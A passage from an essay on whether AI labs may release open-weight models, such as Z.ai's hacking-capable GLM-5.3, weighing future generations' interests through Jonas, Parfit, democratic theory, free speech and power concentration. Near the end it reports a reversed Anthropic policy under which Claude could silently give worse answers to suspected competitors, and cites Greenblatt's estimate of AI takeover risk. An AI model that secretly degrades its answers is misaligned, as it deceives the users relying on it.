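Many releasers will say that they are averting an evil, as Z.ai did with its "open shield" argument. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance that AI wipes out humanity, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Jonas's absolute limit rules out Aaronson's bet. Z.ai's argument is harder to dismiss, because Jonas advised giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones, and here there are bad forecasts both for releasing and for not releasing. Poorly defended hospitals may stay vulnerable if nobody publishes models like Z.ai's, but publishing them may give attackers better tools. To qualify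 for Jonas's exception, a releaser would need to show that the evil is real and that nothing less dangerous would avert it. Z.ai was already finding security flaws with its own models, so it could help defenders without a release.

Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds the foundations of this ethics weak. Jonas derives our duty to the future from a purpose he sees in living nature, and Guillaume thinks Jonas never establishes the metaphysics this requires. But the simpler point about gambling does not depend on that metaphysics, because someone who sees no purpose in nature can still think it wrong to bet another person's house.

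### Whom does the release wrong?

Unlike Unlucky and the owner of the house, later generations do not yet exist when someone takes a risk with what is theirs. Parfit showed that this matters because anything that changes when people meet, marry or have sex also changes who is born. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, though they might have had a different child. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

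Parfit's best-known example is the Risky Policy. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the one that gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a century but buries nuclear waste where earthquakes may eventually happen. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which has no effect on them until it kills them at about 40. Their lives are short but worth living, and none of them would have existed if the community had chosen the safer policy. So the Risky Policy was not worse for them than the alternative. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem.

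An important AI release could change who is born by changing which jobs people take, where they live and how they spend their evenings, and so which children they conceive. Parfit thought it plausible that, a century or two after a major social or economic choice, nobody in the community would have existed if the choice had gone the other way. McMahan (2021), in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, expects large shifts in energy and social policy to change the identities of the vast majority of people within about 100 years. If a model published in 2026 leads to a disaster in 2226, the victims probably cannot say that they would have been better off without the release.

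The release also endangers people whose existence does not depend on it, namely everyone already alive and every child born within nine months of it. If much of the danger from a hacking model comes in its early months, most of its victims can complain that the release made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Some later victims can too. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. His laziness does not affect who is born, so he plainly harms the people who die. The case of a careless guard who lets a thief copy a model's weights is less clear, because what the thief does with them may change many lives and so affect who is born.

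Withholding a model would also affect who is born. If people in 2226 lacked a cure because the laboratory withheld the model, they could not complain either, because they would never have existed if it had been released. So the non-identity problem does not favour releasing over withholding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the problem affects a very large share of our choices about the future, including many that seem to have nothing to do with who is born.

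One reply is that an act can violate people's rights without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward described an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, people in 2226 may have a right not to be exposed to a deadly risk for a small gain, even if they owe their existence to whoever exposed them to it. Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, considers a related view, that you harm someone if you stand in the right relation to a harm they suffer. On this view, the people who chose the Risky Policy harmed its victims, whatever would have happened otherwise.

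Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right, as the man who wrote to *The Times* could have. But he admitted that we cannot assume they all would. A woman dying at 40 might well be glad she had lived and still refuse to excuse the people who buried the waste. Even if she did waive her right, they could not have relied on her waiver, since they acted centuries before she could give it.

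Another reply does not require a victim. Parfit imagines two medical programmes, with money for only one. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that disables the children they are carrying. The second would test women who plan to conceive and advise some of them to wait two months, so that they would have different, healthy children. Either would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Only the first would cure any children, but Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile. He concluded that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life, whoever they are.

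Derek Parfit knew that his principle for comparing outcomes with the same number of people does not cover choices that change how many people live, and he spent much of the rest of his career looking for one that did. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he favoured principles that count causing someone to exist as a possible benefit to that person. But if we object to a release only because it makes the future worse, our objection does not depend on anyone's permission being missing, and we need not show that anyone else was entitled to decide.

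Philosophers who follow Scanlon think we owe duties to people under general descriptions, a reply that better fits the question of standing. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs whichever children are crossing, even though he could not have named them. Similarly, a laboratory could owe something to "patients who depend on hospital computers in 2126", whoever they turn out to be. Once those patients exist, each can make the complaint open to anyone in that position.

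Parfit warned about descriptions of this kind. A general who changes sides whenever he is about to lose might boast that he always makes his own side the winning side. "His side" then refers to different armies, just as "her child" can refer to different children. The warning matters if we claim that a release makes patients in 2126 worse off, since different patients would have existed without it. But Scanlon's followers need not claim this. They can say that the laboratory ignored an interest that any patient would have, and that each actual patient is entitled to resent this.

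### Children, cities and the risks of waiting

If it were always wrong to impose serious risks on people without their consent, it would be wrong to have children. Every child will suffer to some degree, will die and has a small chance of a terrible life, and no child agreed to this. Shiffrin thinks having children is morally more troubling than people suppose and that parents owe their children a great deal because of it, though she does not say it is always wrong. Most people would sooner conclude that consent cannot matter that much.

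Building a city also binds people not yet born. In 1590 the warlord Tokugawa Ieyasu made his headquarters at Edo, now Tokyo. More than 30 million people live in and around the city today, where earthquakes are a serious danger. It would be strange to say that Ieyasu lacked standing to move there because today's residents had not agreed.

These cases differ from a dangerous release in ways that have little to do with consent. Parents usually stay to look after the child, the law limits how they may treat it, and they take a risk that most people think was worth taking in their own case. Tokyo grew through centuries of separate decisions, and its residents have learned to build for earthquakes. Some of them can leave, though by Hume's argument others can't afford to. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous model creates a danger for a whole generation in one step. It then has no further control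 over what happens, and it may no longer exist when the harm comes.

Withholding a model can also leave later people in danger without their consent. If every choice that seriously affected them required their consent, the laboratory would have no permissible option. The argument against release therefore depends on a reason to treat the two choices differently. One possible reason is that releasing a model creates a danger, while withholding it only fails to remove one, but many consequentialists would reject this distinction. A better reason is that a laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold, though this does not help people who are harmed while it waits.

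Without the consent of people not yet born, a releaser cannot answer their complaint by saying that they agreed to the release, and has to offer the people who bear the risk some other justification that they could reasonably accept. But missing consent does not by itself make a release wrong or show that the releaser lacked standing.

### A release with a 90% chance of going well

Suppose a laboratory can publish a model that has a 90% chance of greatly benefiting later generations and a 10% chance of doing them lasting harm. A typical later life has a quality of 100 if the laboratory withholds the model, 120 if the release goes well and 60 if it goes badly. A life at 60 is much poorer but still worth living. In the table, a complaint is the amount someone loses because the laboratory did not choose differently.

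| Test | Release | Withhold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 114 | 100 | Release |
| Consent of people who want the best average prospects | 114 | 100 | Release |
| Consent of people who want the best worst case | 60 | 100 | Withhold |
| Largest complaint, reduced in line with its probability | 4 | 18 | Release |
| Largest complaint at full size | 40 | 20 | Withhold |

If the benefits and the harm last equally long, the release has an expected value of 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 60 = 114, compared with 100 for withholding. But suppose the benefits lasted two generations, because someone would have found another way to provide them by then, and the harm lasted ten. The expected gain would then be 0.9 × 20 × 2 = 36 and the expected loss 0.1 × 40 × 10 = 40, so withholding would be slightly better.

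Hypothetical consent gives two answers because philosophers disagree about how people behind a veil of ignorance would treat risk. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst case when choosing the basic principles of a society. He did not recommend this for every decision, and he thought it made most sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities. Someone with an intermediate attitude to risk, who considers halving the quality of life as bad as doubling it is good, would accept this release but would refuse it if failure left people at 10 instead of 60, even though the expected value would still be 109.

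Followers of Scanlon compare the complaints of individuals, but they disagree about whether to discount a complaint by the probability of the harm. If they discount, the complaint against release is 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the complaint against withholding is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If they don't, the complaint against release is larger, because the person living at 60 has lost 40, which is more than anyone loses through withholding. But refusing to discount would probably also rule out driving, since traffic is sure to kill somebody.

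The table also gives everyone the same prospects. A patient at a badly defended hospital might gain only 5 if the release goes well and lose 80 if it goes badly. On average she would lose 3.5, so the laboratory could not tell her that she would have agreed to the release for her own good. It could only say that other people's expected gains outweighed her expected loss.

Every test in the table also applies to one release at a time. Häggström warns that a risk someone would accept once becomes much larger if every developer accepts it for every new model. After seven independent releases, each as risky as this one, lasting harm would be more likely than not.

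A laboratory that wanted to publish a model's weights could choose to judge the release by expected value, calculate it honestly and conclude that it should go ahead, while the patient could reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a test that counts her complaint in full. Both tests have serious defenders, but the weights would already be public by the time she objected.

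## Democratic authority over later generations

The laboratory with a 90% chance of success could decide for itself how much weight to give a patient's complaint. A public vote would take that decision away from the laboratory. If the public had voted on whether Z.ai should publish GLM-5.3, people who depend on hospitals could have taken part alongside people who sell software, and a majority is less likely than the most optimistic laboratory to misjudge the danger. However, every voter would have been alive in 2026. People alive then clearly have a better claim than Z.ai to decide for themselves, but it is harder to say whether they have any claim to decide for people born in 2126.

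### Who should have a vote

Nobody can hold a vote until someone has decided who may take part, so political philosophers look for a principle that defines the electorate. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under its main rival, the all-subjected principle, only people who must obey the decision should have a say.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the all-affected principle its best-known defence in a 2007 article. He argued that giving votes only to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because nobody knows who they are until the vote is over, and the result depends on who voted. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone likely to be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts as an ideal that nearly everybody on Earth would have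 a vote on nearly every decision. By this standard, even a national referendum on GLM-5.3 would have been too narrow, since attackers can use the model against hospitals anywhere.

Robert Nozick objected to the all-affected principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of a woman who has received proposals from four men. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it, because the decision is hers. Z.ai could argue that it may likewise do as it pleases with the weights because it made them. But the rejected suitors never had a right to marry her. The all-affected principle is most convincing when people could lose something they have a right to, such as the life of a patient whose hospital is attacked.

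The all-affected principle is also impossible to satisfy for people not yet born, whom Goodin calls "ontologically disenfranchised" because no law could give them a vote. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so we don't breach the principle by leaving them out. The non-identity problem would support him if affecting people required making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. But if a decision made in 2026 kills a woman in 2126, it has surely affected her in the ordinary sense.

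The all-subjected principle gives a claim to vote to the people a decision would rule. If, as Gosseries argues, the living cannot rule people born after they have died, the unborn have no such claim. A patient alive today would have no claim to vote on the release of GLM-5.3 either, because the release imposes no commands on anyone. She would have a claim to vote only on a law that allowed or banned such releases.

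But Gosseries finds the all-subjected principle hard to justify. Under it, people would be entitled to a vote if a government banned them from landing on an island, but not if it destroyed the island, even though destroying it keeps people off far more reliably. He asks why we should need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice creams but not to decide whether humanity survives. He adds that avoiding demands we cannot meet doesn't count in a principle's favour. If later people ought to have a say and can't, fewer of our decisions are legitimate than we had hoped. A release is much more like destroying the island than banning people from landing on it, so his criticism applies directly to releases.

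### Jefferson, Madison and the debts of the dead

Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy its produce without using it up. Jefferson concluded that no generation may leave its debts to the next. In his example, if the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa and squandered the money on food and drink, the French of 1789 would owe the lenders nothing. He thought generations were related to each other as independent nations are.

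Because generations overlap, Jefferson needed a date on which one generation's authority would end. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that in a country with a constant number of births each year, half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and argued that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions, bribery and unfair representation make it hard for a majority to repeal anything.

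In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that people would fight over property each time the laws protecting it were about to expire. He preferred to assume that people tacitly accept the laws they do not reject. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion may fairly pass on part of the bill, because conquest would have harmed its descendants too. Madison required only that the debts handed down not exceed the benefits.

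A release is more like a debt than a law, but neither of Jefferson's remedies works on it, because nobody can make published weights expire or declare them void. Madison's argument from tacit assent also fails. Leaving an old law in place implies assent only because a parliament could repeal it, and no parliament can withdraw GLM-5.3 from circulation. Madison's weighing of the benefits and burdens passed to later generations is more useful to a releaser, because Z.ai could present its "open shield" as similar to a debt incurred to repel an invasion. But Madison was writing about debts that legislatures contract in public, whereas Z.ai weighed the benefits and burdens itself.

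Edmund Burke and Thomas Paine soon had a similar argument in print. In 1790 Burke defended inherited institutions and described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Paine answered in 1791 that governing from beyond the grave was "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". They disagreed about what the living may do with their inheritance, but both limited the power of the living over their successors. Burke compared the living to tenants who must not waste the estate, while Paine thought each generation should be as free as the ones before it.

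Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes a generation's jurisdictional sovereignty (roughly, its legal authority to decide) from its effective sovereignty (its real power to shape what happens). An irreversible release leaves later parliaments with their legal authority but reduces their real power.

### Reversing a vote and reversing its effects

One reason for people who lose a vote to accept the result is that they may win the next vote and undo it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that the essential feature of democracy is that "nothing is decided definitively". *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017) points out that this means little unless people can undo a decision's consequences as well as the decision itself. Germany reversed its decision to use nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023, but somebody will have to look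 after the waste for thousands of years.

Later generations can replace a constitution more easily than they can get rid of nuclear waste. The German constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon certain basic principles, but Germans could still adopt a new constitution. No later generation can undo the publication of GLM-5.3. If a vote on a release like that one favours publication, opponents cannot reverse the release later, whereas supporters who lose can try again.

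Suppose a parliament votes every year on whether to allow a certain release, and each vote has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one vote passes is about 52% over seven years and 88% over twenty. Because the release is irreversible, one approval overrides all earlier refusals. So over time, the most permissive parliament decides the outcome, just as the most permissive laboratory does when several could make the release at the same time.

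In practice the votes would not be independent, and a later parliament might approve the release for a good reason, such as better defences. That parliament would also represent some people who had not been born when the first vote was held. Still, Goodin notes that democracies have reason to require more than a simple majority for big decisions such as constitutional amendments, and the fact that supporters could keep trying is another reason to require it here. If the votes were independent and a two-thirds rule cut the chance of approval from 10% a year to 2%, the chance of at least one approval in twenty annual votes would fall from 88% to 33%.

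### If everyone alive agreed

Suppose every living person understood the risks of a release and voted for it. Everyone alive, including today's patient, would have accepted the danger, and the releaser would have far more support than any has had so far. But people born later would be like a minority that had permanently lost a vote it never took part in.

Goodin denies that one electorate may bind another. He argues that people should make their own laws, and that our successors have the same claim to do so as we have. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because our reasons for respecting a person's choices don't extend to a choice to give up choosing. The comparison would fit a release that threatened to end self-government, but it fits GLM-5.3 much less well, because that release took away one option and left later people many others.

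Germany's constitutional court limited what a living majority could do on similar grounds in March 2021, in a case that Gosseries describes. Parliament had passed a climate law that allowed high emissions until 2030. The court found that the steep cuts this would require afterwards would endanger practically every kind of freedom. Parliament therefore could not use up the freedom of people living in the 2030s, even by democratic vote. However, many of those people were already alive, and some of them had brought the case. The court held that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights, although the state has a general duty to protect them.

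If majorities had no authority over anything irreversible, they could not authorise some plainly good choices. In 1968 doctors working in Dhaka published evidence that a drink of water, sugar and salts could replace most of the intravenous fluid that cholera patients needed. The treatment has since saved tens of millions of lives, and the knowledge of it can no longer be withdrawn. Publishing it did not usurp the rights of later generations, and a public vote to support the doctors would not have done so either. Keeping the treatment secret, even temporarily, would also have been irreversible for the patients who died without it.

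The argument is more plausible if it depends on how likely later people are to want the lost option back. Hardly anyone will wish that nobody knew how to treat cholera. Some people may well wish that criminals did not have a capable hacking model, and far more would wish that nobody had a model that helped people make biological weapons. Andrae similarly asks whether voters may restrict their successors' options *über Gebühr*, or unduly, which implies that some restrictions may be acceptable. On this version of the argument, a living public can have authority over an irreversible choice, but it has less authority the more likely later people are to want to undo that choice.

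Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, also rejects the demand that later generations be wholly self-determining. He thinks the demand contradicts itself because we will affect them whatever we do. He recommends "reflective paternalism" towards them instead. Parents can usually be trusted with paternalism because they love their children, but a voter in 2026 has no such tie to someone living in 2126.

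### Trustees and commissioners

Goodin uses arithmetic to show how quickly family feeling weakens over generations. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive now will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years later. (Goodin gives 256, which is the figure for eight generations, not ten.) Each of those descendants will have 1,023 other ancestors in our generation. Nobody can take a parent's interest in so many strangers, so Goodin would rely on legal duties, perhaps with a commissioner who complains when the government breaks them. A majority could still ignore the commissioner or abolish the post, though Goodin thinks that would be undemocratic. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term.

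In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) proposes trustees who would protect only later people's ability to govern themselves. We can't know much about what people will want in 2126, but we can assume they will need some way of deciding together. We should therefore leave them at least as much democratic control as we have. This argument avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't depend on which people are born.

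Thompson partly models his trustees on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people. His trustees would have less power. They could suspend a government action that seriously threatened later self-government, but a court would then review their objection. They could also require the government to justify any such harm in a "posterity impact statement". He offers these powers as speculative examples.

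Thompson's trustees could have done little about GLM-5.3, because they would supervise governments and a company released the model. Criminals who attack hospitals also do not usually prevent elections. The trustees would have a stronger case against a model that helped a ruler watch and manipulate a whole population, but they would still need some power over the company that wanted to publish it.

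Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 act. The commissioner advises Welsh public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course of action. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or impose a fine, and the scheme does not cover private companies. The post may still carry some influence. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, criticised plans for a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped them in 2019, citing the cost and the environmental damage.

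The UN's Declaration on Future Generations is weaker still, because it is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to stop a government or company from doing anything. Member states adopted it in September 2024, promising to take later people's interests into account and to review their progress at a meeting a few years later.

No trustee or commissioner can have a mandate from people who do not exist yet. This problem is less serious if a trustee can only delay a release than if she can approve one, because a successor can end a delay.

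### Unelected executives and citizens' assemblies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at almost everything until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. They wanted the public to agree before anyone built such a system, which is much more than a say in how companies release one.

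The following month, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he supported regulation. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) reports the same admission, but also presents Amodei as explaining why voters should not decide AI's future.

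Amodei is unelected, as are other executives, including the heads of drug companies. But a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new medicine, and the regulator answers to an elected government. Whether someone with public authority can overrule Amodei matters more than his being unelected.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, doubts that Amodei would ever accept a fully subordinate position. In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which would take years to arrange. Earlier that year he had said that representative governments might contribute to the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, but not yet, because legislatures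 are so slow. Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks extraordinarily powerful AI could arrive in 2027, long before such arrangements would be ready. Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable, but it justifies dividing control among several governments rather than leaving it with him in the meantime.

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres calls it tyranny to build superintelligence without the public's permission. Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman spoke of letting large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which never happened. Torres expects that voters would end the project, and cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. But the survey does not show how people would vote. They can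 worry about a technology without wanting to ban it, and ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

Torres and Lovely mostly criticise companies whose best models are closed. Anthropic could still withdraw Claude if a legislature or a referendum required it, although the effects of building it might last. A company that publishes its models' weights, as Z.ai does, cannot obey an order to recall them, so the complaint that nobody asked the public is stronger against Z.ai than against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

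In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a way to consult the public about AI. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. People from many countries would then discuss the resulting draft online. The last step would use citizens' assemblies, which are groups of people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue together and make recommendations. National assemblies would send their conclusions to a global one, which could change or replace the draft.

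Landemore admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the companies' own models would summarise the answers. *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey covering 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The final document would not bind anyone, but Landemore hopes it would gain authority gradually, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

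In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, suggest another use for a global assembly (Landemore, 2026). Laboratories and governments might all be willing to slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. If the laboratories hire the inspectors and set the limits, the inspectors cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of laboratories and governments might be a more credible witness.

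Two professors at McGill University, writing in Stuff, warn that public consultation on AI can become "participation-washing". Organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep the decision for themselves. The professors argue that public input is not governance if it can be overruled. In 2023, for example, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a version of Claude, but the company remained free to ignore them.

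An advisory assembly can influence policy if someone with power acts on its advice. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended relaxing the country's ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and about two thirds of voters agreed. France's citizens' convention on climate had less success. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. The Irish assembly got its authority from the referendum that followed, but later generations cannot hold a referendum on an AI release made in 2026.

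The timing of an assembly matters as much as its powers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly, or judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Only limits set in advance would help with an irreversible release. If an assembly had ruled in October 2026 that Z.ai should not have published GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have apologised and promised to ask next time, but the copies already distributed would have remained.

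## The freedom to release, and withholding as a choice made for others

Many defenders of open weights believe that developers have a right to publish their own models, which would leave a citizens' assembly with nothing to decide. Others argue that keeping powerful models private would be worse for later generations than publishing them, because it would leave a few companies in control or make a greater disaster more likely. A laboratory that withholds a model also makes a choice for people it has not asked.

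### Publishing without permission

Outside AI, most people accept that you may publish what you have made unless doing so would seriously endanger others. The argument from liberty starts from this premise and adds that whoever wants to stop you must show the danger. On this argument, if nobody has shown that a particular model poses such a danger, its developer may publish it without asking anyone.

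Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, defends a careful version of this freedom in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce that danger rather than just move the download to another country. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and ordinary abuse don't count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached this level, though he expected that one eventually would.

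For lesser harms, Buytaert would give duties to everyone who controls part of the process. Developers would answer for testing the model and deciding to release it, companies that build products with it would answer for what it can do inside those products, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences and bars can lose their licences. Dividing duties this way should work well for a hospital's own software, because whoever builds it can stop the model from deleting records. It is much less effective against an attacker who downloads the weights and builds a product with no such limits.

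GLM-5.3 would probably have passed Buytaert's test, since even Anthropic described it as a tool for cyberattacks, not mass killing. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon would be a harder case than he suggests. If laboratories in five countries could each publish such a model, every government could argue that someone else would publish one anyway, and none would have grounds to block a release. The test works here only if the governments apply it to all five releases together.

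Putting the burden of proof on the government causes another difficulty, because the developer has most of the evidence before a release. The published outside assessments of GLM-5.3, for example, came after its weights were released. A government that must produce clear evidence but cannot examine the model will usually lose. Buytaert concedes that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release, because publication could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Someone who takes that seriously can still put the burden of proof on the government, but should let it examine the model first.

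### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, the argument from liberty is also a constitutional one. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that make people get permission before they publish. If model weights are speech, courts might strike down a law requiring a licence to release them.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued over export rules that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because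 they work mainly as instructions for machines. This seems right about how people use them, since people run Z.ai's 753-billion-parameter model on computers and don't read its numbers to learn the company's views.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If so, a government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law to restrict them. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defends a position between these two. It treats AI systems as tools that people may use for expression or for other purposes, such as designing proteins. Tools for expression have some constitutional protection, but less than speech.

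In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that the censor must prove its case, decide quickly and let a court review the decision promptly. A regulator under similar rules could stop a dangerous release, but it could not delay a developer's application indefinitely. Such rules would address a fair complaint about licensing without giving developers a right to publish whatever they want.

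The free-speech argument is stronger for a training method than for weights, because a paper that explains a method is plainly meant for people to read. But nobody can retract a published method either. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren knew that he was restricting a basic freedom, but he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Warren may have been right that wrongly allowing publication was the worse mistake, but his order didn't stop other publishers from printing the information.

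Even a clear constitutional right would not fully answer the hospital, since a lawful release can still wrong somebody. It would also give little protection to Z.ai, a Chinese company publishing from abroad. Americans who wanted to download GLM-5.3 might have a better claim, since the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications.

### Control in a few hands

The premises of the argument from power are that AI will become as basic to society as electricity, that a handful of companies will control it if developers withhold their best models, and that the companies' control may be irreversible. If publishing the weights would prevent this, then withholding them endangers the freedom of later generations.

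Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which opposed proposals to license the most advanced models. He expected people who had a model's weights to use it to build better ones and keep widening their lead over customers of restricted services. Others would try to steal the weights or get jobs that gave them access. He feared that the winners could become "more powerful than any state" and that the rules' effects might be "impossible to undo".

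No company had gained that kind of power by late 2026, and open models trailed closed ones by months. But Howard's warning was about licensing laws, and Chinese companies had remained free to publish, so this does not refute him. Some concentration did happen without such laws. In 2023 Howard thought a company could get its own leading model for about $100 million. Three years later Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, put the cost in the billions.

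Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* illustrates his fear with a policy that Anthropic adopted, then reversed after researchers objected. Under the policy, Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Konwinski thought the bad decision mattered less than the fact that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

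A hospital could make the same complaint about Z.ai. If Anthropic is not entitled to decide who may do advanced AI research, it is hard to see why Z.ai is entitled to decide that everyone, including criminals, may have a capable hacking model. Konwinski wants a "research commons", funded with public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work with the most advanced models. That would spread power among more people without necessarily putting every model on the internet.

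Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, also sees power as the main issue. According to *Media Monitor*, she thinks the clearest argument for open models is to prevent power from becoming concentrated and to treat AI as a public good. In 2023 she led a report warning that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish. The two views are compatible, because one can want most models to be open and still want to withhold the dangerous ones.

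AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) puts the danger more strongly, warning of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, December 2026) presents open models as a way for activists to resist authoritarian governments. A dissident who runs a model on her own computer does not depend on a foreign company that may cut her off or hand over her messages.

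These are good reasons to want open models, but they do not justify every release. The dissident needs a private and capable assistant, and a model that is a few months old, or not specially trained to find security flaws, might serve her just as well. Publishing the weights gives people this year's model but not the computing power to build next year's. One release therefore does little to break up a concentrated industry, though a steady supply of open models gives customers alternatives.

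### A case for openness that counts the deaths

The argument from consequences is unusual because its best-known advocate starts by accepting that release could kill a great many people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) after Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons such as dangerous viruses. He estimated that if companies published the weights of models with this ability, perhaps 100,000 more people would die each year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

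Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many terrorists are even slightly competent.

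Valuing each life at between $1 million and $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that publishing the weights would bring that much more ordinary economic benefit than selling access to the same model. He still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about a later disaster. He gives AI about a 30% chance of taking over from humanity, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from this and related causes. Open weights let outside researchers retrain models and study how they work inside, which might help prevent a takeover. They also let the public see what AI can do.

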